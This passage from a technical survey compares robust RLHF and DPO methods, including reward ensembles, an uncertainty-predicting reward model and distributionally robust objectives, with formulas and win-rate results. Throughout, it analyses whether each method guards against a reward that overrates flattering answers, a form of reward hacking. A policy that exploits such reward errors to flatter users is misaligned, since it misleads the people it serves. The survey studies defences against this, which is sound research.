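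*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) uses a reward model with several output heads and trains the policy on a balance between the main score and the lowest head's score, which serves as the worst case. This resembles the weighted sum that Xu and Mannor proposed for robust Markov decision processes. The researchers report that the method consistently beat standard training on several benchmarks, but a later comparison had the opposite result.

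### A reward model that predicts its own uncertainty

That comparison comes from Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. Their reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. To predict a rater's choice, it averages the Bradley–Terry formula over the possible score differences:

P(y beats y′) = mean of 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where z is normal with mean μ − μ′ and variance σ² + σ′². Training raises the probability of the choices that raters made. This tends to narrow the distributions where the model predicts those choices correctly and widen them where it doesn't.

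Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses, rather than using σ directly. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. The reward for PPO is μ minus 10 times the average overlap.

They trained a policy with 3 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. The table gives each method's highest win rate and the training step at which it occurred. The untrained policy won 14.6% of comparisons.

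| Reward used for training | Step of highest win rate | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Mean of five | 896 | 47.0% |
| Minimum of five | 896 | 50.3% |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| Reward-robust RLHF | 832 | 40.7% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline in performance, but only using the ensemble's minimum reward gave a higher peak than the single reward model, by 1.2 points. This gain is much smaller than Coste and colleagues' results would suggest. This may be because people made the comparisons in this experiment and the judge was independent of the reward models, so errors the reward models shared could lower the measured result.

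Sun and colleagues' method did best, and in their tests using overlap gave better policies than subtracting a multiple of σ. But it isn't clear that overlap measures doubt about the reward. Suppose most responses have a mean score of 5 and every distribution has a standard deviation of 1. A typical response's distribution then overlaps almost completely with the others, so its penalty is about 10. A flattering answer with a mean of 8 has an overlap of 0.32, so its penalty is about 3.2. The penalties would increase the flattering answer's lead from 3 points to almost 10.

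Another of their experiments tested how the method responds to a consistent bias by reversing a growing share of the labels in the training data. The model's uncertainty rose until half the labels were wrong, then fell as the reversed preference became the majority, so the model grew more confident in the wrong answer. The same would happen if most raters liked flattery and the designers did not.

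Coste and colleagues used policies with 1.4 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues used policies with 3 billion. We can't infer from their results how well these methods work at the scale of current production models, or whether developers use them at that scale.

### Preparing for different prompts

Some methods called "distributionally robust" keep the reward fixed and prepare the policy for different data. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make both stages of training robust in this sense. They first fit a reward model to do well on the worst reweighting of the comparisons. They then train the policy on the worst reweighting of the prompts, in four steps:

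1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the policy answer them.
2. Score each answer with the fixed reward model and subtract the KL term.
3. Find the weights on the prompts that give the lowest average score, while moving at most a fraction ρ of the total weight.
4. Update the policy using those weights.

With ten prompts and ρ = 0.1, the adversary takes all the weight from the highest-scoring prompt and adds it to the lowest-scoring one. Training against this adversary can help when users ask harder questions than those in the training data. Like risk aversion, though, reweighting can't correct a wrong score, so it doesn't protect against a reward that scores flattery too highly.

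Mandal and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets within ε of the best robust policy after a number of updates that grows like log(1/ε), though each update needs a batch that grows roughly like 1/ε⁴. The main coverage assumption is that the current policy never gives too little probability to the responses that the best robust policy uses. The proof covers a different policy update from the PPO variant in their experiments, and the guarantee applies to the reward that the algorithm maximises.

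Accuracy was the share of comparisons in which a policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. With ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on one unfamiliar dataset and from 59.9% to 61.6% on another. Other values of ρ gave no consistent improvement.

On a third benchmark, accuracy on reasoning tasks rose by 10 points in a single run. All of that gain came from one of the seven subsets, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy fell on the other six. Training the reward model with a very large ρ lowered its average accuracy on this benchmark from 72.3% to 46.4%, because the training had to account for too many unlikely datasets.

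### Preparing for different preferences

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions of DPO in which an adversary can change the whole distribution of prompts, responses and preferences. One version limits the changes by KL divergence, the other by Wasserstein distance. With a KL limit and a fixed dataset, the adversary can only give existing comparisons more or less weight, so it cannot make flattery lose if flattery never loses in the data. A Wasserstein limit also allows small changes to the comparisons themselves.

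Xu and colleagues bound the error in the learned parameters, assuming a simple class of policies and data that cover the relevant features. The bound shrinks like n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. They also trained Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on preferences from one reward model, tested them on different objectives, and report better results than with standard DPO.

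Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that changing everything at once makes training too cautious, because the adversary can concentrate on very unlikely prompts and responses. They let it change only the probability q that a rater prefers the first response. The worst-case probability has a simple formula, apart from limits at 0 and 1:

q ± √(ρ · q(1 − q))

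The adversary picks the sign that goes against the policy's current preference. In the earlier example where 60% of raters agree with H1 and 40% with H2, flattery beats the plain answer 57% of the time, so q is 57%. If the policy favours flattery and ρ is 0.1, the worst-case probability is 41%, so the plain answer wins. If all the raters agree with H1, q is 95% and the worst case is 88%. If every recorded vote favours flattery, q is 100% and the adversary can't change it.

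This method therefore protects against some errors in the reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, changing the preference from 57% to 41% moves the difference between the two rewards from 0.28 to −0.35. But the protection is strongest where raters disagree and disappears where they are unanimous. The method also requires a probability for each comparison, and with a single yes-or-no label per pair and no smoothing, it reduces to ordinary DPO.

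Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, separate three kinds of change and limit each one independently. The proportions of different user groups can change, the prompts within a group can change, and so can the preferences of people in that group. For the last kind, the adversary may reverse each label with probability up to ρ. If the policy's implied reward for the preferred response is m points above the other, the loss becomes

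log(1 + exp(−m)) + ρm

In ordinary DPO, increasing m always reduces the loss. Here the loss is lowest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.2 for ρ = 0.1. Training therefore does not push the policy to become extremely confident about any one comparison.

Jian and Yang prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks like n^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is now the size of the smallest group. Their coverage assumption is that the differences between paired responses vary in every feature direction, so the data contain information about every weight. They report that their method matches or beats standard and robust versions of DPO under several kinds of shift.

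Their set leaves the candidate responses unchanged, because the dataset fixes which pairs the raters compared. The adversary can change a recorded preference between two of these responses, but it can't lower the reward of a response that first appears when the policy trains on a learned reward model. To guard against a reward model that overrates new responses, developers need a set of reward functions that also covers responses outside the dataset.
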